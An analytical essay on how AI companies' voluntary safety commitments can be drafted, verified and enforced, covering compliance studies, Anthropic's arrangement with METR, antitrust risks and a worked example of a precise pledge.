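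Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Since April 2025 it has been willing to release a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and to consider releasing a "critical risk" one if a rival has already released something similar. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if it rigorously confirms that the rival's release has changed the risks, finds that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

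Those conditions make OpenAI's clause easier to enforce than Google DeepMind's. If employees leaked a document showing that OpenAI had quietly relaxed a safeguard because of a rival's release, the missing acknowledgment would be easy to prove. Google DeepMind's sentence doesn't specify what the company will do if others fail to adopt similar protocols, so it is hard to see how the company could break it.

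The companies have a serious argument for these clauses. If a rival has already released to the public a model that can help with cyberattacks, withholding a similar one may greatly disadvantage a careful developer while protecting very few people. But each company would rely on its own assessment of the others, and a single release could give all three a reason to relax their precautions, though none is required to. Only OpenAI expressly promises to remain more careful than the rival.

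### What compliance studies have found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight pledges they had made to the Biden administration. It uses a detailed rubric based on the pledges and gives credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

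The zeros measure disclosure more than security. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose how would score the same as one that barely protected them. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. The results also reflect an earlier period, since the pledges predate the current policies and the state laws that now require some of these disclosures.

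In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the policies themselves. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the low scores partly reflect weak practice across the industry. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

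Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its grade applies to a version the company no longer uses. The grades also do not measure whether companies followed their frameworks, since a company could fully comply with a bad one.

Evidence about compliance with a particular policy is scarcer, and much of it comes from the companies. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed several shortcomings in addition to late evaluations. It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to confirm the required safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the rules, for example by doubling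 the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the requirement for a sixfold margin.

The explanation was reasonable, since rushing a test can make it worse. The episode also shows that a company can loosen a precise promise in a policy it controls. Anthropic could identify its lapses only because the original wording was specific, and it responded by making some of that wording more flexible.

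METR's reviews are more independent, though they assess Anthropic's reasoning more than its compliance. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was willing to disagree publicly with the company that had given it access, but the RSP does not require Anthropic to change its plans in response.

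### What a score can prove in court

An investor who sued an AI developer over a 17% security score would probably lose on a motion to dismiss, because the investor wouldn't have identified a false or misleading statement. A low grade for a framework doesn't show a violation of SB 53 either, because the law lets companies set most of their own standards.

Even at trial, an expert would have to defend a score. A judge would ask whether the scoring method was reliable, and the company's lawyers would ask why one criterion counted as much as another. They could probably find a defensible set of weights that gave their client a higher score. OpenAI's score of 83%, though high, did not stop several states from suing it over its safety claims, and would not disprove the allegation that a particular sentence about its sandboxes was false.

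The research behind a score could be much more useful than the total. If a company claimed to have disclosed how it met every White House pledge, the researchers' notes on what they could not find would be evidence against that claim. If a company had received a study before repeating a claim, the study could help show that the company knew about the problem. A survey of twelve frameworks could help establish what developers normally do, which affects how much testing a reasonable investor would infer from a phrase such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". In a negligence case, the survey could help show which precautions were common.

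A company's own admissions are stronger evidence, because courts generally let the other side use them. Anthropic would find it hard to dispute its own 2024 list of lapses. But because Anthropic published the list, it would be difficult to argue that the company hid those lapses from anyone who read it. METR's criticism in February presents the same difficulty. A claimant would get more from the unredacted reports, which a court could order Anthropic to produce if the case reached discovery.

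## Drafting a commitment that can be checked and enforced

Better drafting could fix many of the weaknesses in current policies, such as conditions that only the company can judge. A commitment that outsiders can check and somebody can enforce needs ten parts.

| Part | What the text should settle | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Which legal entity makes the promise, and for which subsidiaries | A dispute over who "we" are, as with BHP and the Fundão dam |
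| Defined trigger | A measurable event that starts the duty | The company privately concludes that the duty hasn't begun |
| Required act | What the company will do, in terms a stranger could check | Any test at all counts as "appropriate" testing |
| Deadline | A date, or a number of days after the trigger | The promise never falls due |
| Published evidence | Which results the public will see | Only employees know about a breach |
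| Outside verifier | Who checks, with what access and at whose expense | The company grades its own work |
| Listed exceptions | Every situation that excuses the company | The company thinks of an excuse afterwards |
| Notice before amendment | How long the old text stays in force after the company announces a change | The company drops the promise the day before it would cost money |
| Someone with standing | Who may enforce the promise | A breach endangers the public but gives nobody a claim |
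| Remedy | What the company must pay, stop or undo | A court victory changes nothing |

The trigger and the evidence are the hardest parts of an AI safety commitment to write because the science is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, since they don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A company can partly avoid this problem by promising to run a named test and publish the result, instead of promising that its model will be safe. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test even if specialists disagree about what it proves.

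The promise should also specify what the company will test. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

Companies often fail to include a requirement to give notice before they amend a commitment. After employee protests in 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed that commitment in early 2025. Wildeford uses this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* to show that companies can withdraw "whenever they want". A notice period wouldn't have stopped Google, but it would have given customers time to leave and legislators time to respond.

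### Why lawyers prefer vague words

Each of the ten parts gives a plaintiff something to prove. A company can hardly break a promise of "appropriate testing," but it breaks a promise of 2,000 test attempts if it runs any fewer. The company's lawyers have good reason to suggest vaguer wording, because they will be blamed if a specific promise leads to a lawsuit and will get little credit if it makes the product safer.

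But vague wording offers much less protection outside securities law. Consumer law holds a seller responsible for any reasonable reading of its claims, and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project arose from wording that OpenAI called ambiguous. "Software checks our agents' logs every ten minutes" is a narrower claim than "We monitor our agents constantly" and is easier to defend, because it avoids an argument about what "constantly" means. Precision is therefore a small burden when a company describes something it already does, but a much larger one when it promises to do something expensive in the future.

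A good-faith defense could reduce that drawback. SB 53 already excuses a developer's false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Legislators could add a limited excuse for companies that report their own failures. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, waives much of the penalty for companies that find a violation themselves, report it within 21 days and fix it promptly. A similar rule would work for a late safety report, but less well for the release of an untested model, which the company can't fix afterwards.

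Companies can also separate facts from goals, as Anthropic does by keeping its roadmap apart from its firmer promises. This lets a company describe ambitious plans without guaranteeing them. But the company decides which list each item goes on, and could move everything expensive to the list of goals.

Specific warnings help in a similar way, since they may bring a promise within the safe harbor. But the safe harbor covers only lawsuits by investors, and a long enough list of warnings leaves readers unsure whether the company has promised anything.

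The remaining option is to make disclosure mandatory. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require large developers to publish or submit safety documents, so their lawyers can no longer recommend saying nothing, though they can still recommend saying little. New York's requirement for detail should help, but a company will volunteer an expensive and precise promise only if it gets something in return, such as a large customer or a regulator's approval.

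### Punishing only broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found that punishing only developers that break a safety promise can work better than punishing all unsafe conduct, even though it seems perverse to ignore a careless rival that never made one.

Their result comes from a game-theory model in which two teams race for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves faster, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings. The faster team takes the whole prize, and teams that tie share it.

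Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast. Ignoring the small sums that teams earn along the way, two unsafe teams that avoid disaster earn prizes 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones. Both are better off taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But an unsafe team does even better against a safe one, because it wins the whole prize. So if teams copy whoever is most successful, unsafe conduct tends to take over if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, most teams act unsafely even though they would all do better if every team were safe.

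Punishing every unsafe team helps in this middle range, but below 33% it discourages risks that are worth taking in the model. Han and colleagues instead let teams make a commitment to act safely that takes effect only if both agree. A team that breaks its commitment loses speed as punishment, while refusing to commit carries no punishment. They calculated how often each strategy would prevail in a population of 100, with either the betrayed rival or an outside institution imposing the punishment. Commitments produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, and they left teams free to take risks where doing so was beneficial in the model.

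The model's assumptions make this a poor argument against ordinary safety laws. It counts only the racing teams' gains and losses and ignores harm to anyone else. With the numbers above, a 20% risk of disaster would be worth taking, which is hard to accept if the disaster could kill members of the public. The model also assumes that the punisher can see when a team breaks its promise, but outsiders usually can't see what happens inside an AI company. The result does suggest that companies may still make promises despite penalties for breaking them, if they get something valuable in return. In the model, a team that commits gets its rival's restraint.

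### Binding a company beyond its website

A contract with customers is probably the simplest way to make a company's safety promise enforceable, because it gives the customers standing to sue and a remedy. If the customer is a federal agency, the developer's employees can also help enforce the promise. Suppose the contract requires outside testing, and the developer skips the test but bills the agency anyway. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows about this can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which can reach three times the government's loss plus penalties. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle such a case over security flaws in video surveillance software. The employee would have to show that the developer acted knowingly or recklessly and that the testing requirement really mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

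Commitments to a regulator, like those OpenAI made to California and Delaware, can be just as firm, but companies seldom make them unless the regulator has some power over a deal they want.

A company could also put a promise in its corporate charter. In Delaware, changing the charter generally requires approval from both the board and holders of a majority of the shares, so executives can't rewrite it on their own. A shareholder could ask a court to stop a release that the charter prohibits, but the public could not, and shareholders might prefer the profits from the release.

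A company can also post a bond, which is money it loses if a verifier finds a breach. If releasing a model early would earn $400 million and the verifier has a 50% chance of catching the breach, the bond must exceed $800 million to make the breach unprofitable. The bond also needs real money behind it. Coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine, but some states accepted a company's own promise to pay. When Peabody went bankrupt in 2016, it had guaranteed more than $1 billion of restoration this way. A large bond may also be unenforceable, because courts often reject a contractual payment far larger than the other side's likely loss, and the loss from a skipped safety test may be impossible to estimate.

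### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

An outside evaluator who is free to publish can expose a broken promise even when nobody has standing to sue over it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or privileged legal communications, and normally can't see information about the models' internal design.

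Anthropic divides evaluators into three levels, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what to show the evaluators and must approve anything they publish. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove information in preset categories. METR is at the highest level, with the same publication rights as the middle level but much deeper access.

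Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it can't reverse the redaction.

Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the preset categories announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't check most of METR's reasoning.

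METR's access was still useful. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the version METR read, the company conceded that the speed-up might already be more than double. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A lawyer might call the public sentence a half-truth, and nobody could have raised that question without an outside reader.

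Anthropic's right to veto an earlier METR review was a more serious limitation. In that review, published on 20 October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic did not block or redact the review. Still, when a company has a veto, the public can't know whether it has blocked other reviews.

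In September, before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, mainly because it was not independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it accepts free use of the companies' models, though not their cash. Gyges also thought METR's staff of about 35 was too small, and pointed out that Anthropic could simply end the arrangement. METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't resolve, and its public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of independence, but they don't answer the objection that Anthropic could revoke its access. A contract would partly answer that objection if it required Anthropic to give several months' notice before removing the evaluators and let them publish Anthropic's reasons.

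Similar questions will arise about the Accord's outside auditors. The December deadline applies to six named companies and specifies an act and a date, but a company could hire an auditor, show it very little and keep the findings private. Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate, yet it directly pays one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

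### Promises that depend on rivals

In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams protect themselves by committing only if their rivals do. Real companies that try this may violate antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce.

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay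 calling for an industrywide slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair the other three AI businesses, expressed agreement the same day.

The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, since companies may watch each other and independently decide to slow down. Public expressions of support might not be enough. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began months earlier, which would help them if they can prove it. But competitors can form an illegal agreement without meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that film distributors had formed one by knowingly accepting an invitation to take part in a common plan.

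Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding among engineers, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. The AI companies could answer that a shared testing standard, unlike a ban on bidding, may improve the product. That argument is stronger for an agreement about tests than for one about how fast everyone may develop new models.

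Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation, and the First Amendment generally protects such requests. President Trump's support for the Accord does not exempt its signatories, because antitrust immunity ordinarily must come from Congress.

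The safest promise under antitrust law is one that a company will keep whatever its rivals do. If the promise must depend on rivals' conduct, the trigger should be a public fact, such as a rival's published test results, and each company should decide alone how to respond. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay carries less antitrust risk than an agreement between rivals because Anthropic adopted it independently. But to apply it, Anthropic may need information about rivals' unreleased models, and exchanging that information directly would be risky. An evaluator that works with several developers could reduce this risk by publishing a finding about each without revealing their plans, as long as the companies did not use this process to coordinate.

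### A pledge, rewritten

Suppose Example AI, an invented company that has been listed for several years, publishes this pledge: "We are committed to working with independent experts to make sure our most advanced models are safe." It could replace the pledge with the following policy.

> 1. From 1 March 2027, Example AI, Inc. will not release a Covered Model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons.
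> 2. A Covered Model is any model that Example AI or a subsidiary trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later versions.
> 3. The laboratory will have at least 30 days' access to the version that customers will receive, with the same tools. It will make 2,000 attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, using the methods in the published annex. If more than 20 succeed, Example AI will improve its safeguards and the laboratory will repeat the test before any release.
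> 4. Within 10 days of release, Example AI will publish the laboratory's name, the test dates, and the number of attempts and successes. The laboratory may publish its own account, leaving out only details that would help someone make a weapon.
> 5. The laboratory will own no shares in Example AI, and its fee will not depend on the result.
> 6. The only exception is a release to a government agency that requests the model in writing during a public health emergency. Example AI will announce any such release within five days.
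> 7. No change to this policy, including this paragraph, takes effect until 90 days after Example AI publishes it. No change applies to a model already in training.
> 8. This policy is part of every business customer's contract. If Example AI breaks it, the customer may cancel and recover the previous six months' fees, and Example AI will pay $50 million from an escrow account to a named public health charity.

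In June 2027, Example AI releases a Covered Model before the laboratory has finished testing it. The laboratory has made 900 attempts, and 60 have succeeded. The chief executive knows this, but the launch announcement states, "We tested this model in line with our safety policy." The table compares the company's position under each version of the commitment, assuming that the version also appears in the framework SB 53 requires.

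| Legal question | Vague pledge | Precise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is it puffery? | Probably, since "committed" and "safe" set no measure | No, since a court can count the attempts |
| Does the safe harbor apply? | It hardly matters, because the pledge is too vague to support a claim | Probably to the promise, if specific warnings accompany it; not to the launch announcement |
| Did the company deceive consumers? | Perhaps, if customers would assume that the experts were satisfied | Probably, if the false announcement mattered to customers |
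| Is there a breach of contract? | Almost certainly not | Yes; business customers can cancel and claim refunds |
| Did the company violate SB 53? | Hard to show | Yes, by releasing the model and by making a false statement about compliance |

The launch announcement is the same in both cases. Under the vague pledge, it is nearly meaningless, because the company did work with outside experts and the pledge required nothing definite. An investor could call it a half-truth for omitting the 60 successful attempts, but would have to persuade a judge that it implied good results. Under the precise policy, the announcement is false, and the chief executive's knowledge is strong evidence of scienter.

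Specific warnings could protect the original promise from investors, but not the announcement, which describes something the company claims to have already done.

A consumer regulator would again have trouble proving materiality, because many ordinary users would not care about this test. A hospital that received the policy from a salesperson would be a better witness.

The hospital would also have the best contract claim. It would not have to prove that the untested model hurt anyone, because the policy sets the refund in advance. Example AI might challenge the $50 million payment as an excessive penalty, so the refunds are the more reliable remedy. The refunds and the payment together might still cost the company less than it earned by releasing the model early.

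SB 53 would add a civil penalty. Example AI could not argue that the unfinished test might have turned out well, because 60 successes already exceeded the limit of 20. It could argue that the limit was arbitrary, although it chose the limit itself. The limit might be arbitrary, since nothing in the policy shows that 20 successes are safe and 21 are not.

The company could have tried to avoid its commitment by changing the policy. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether a developer can abandon a promise before publishing the new version, but paragraph 7 settles the question for Example AI. Even if the company had announced a change on 1 March, the day the policy took effect, and waited the full 90 days, the old rules would still have applied to the June release if training had begun in January.
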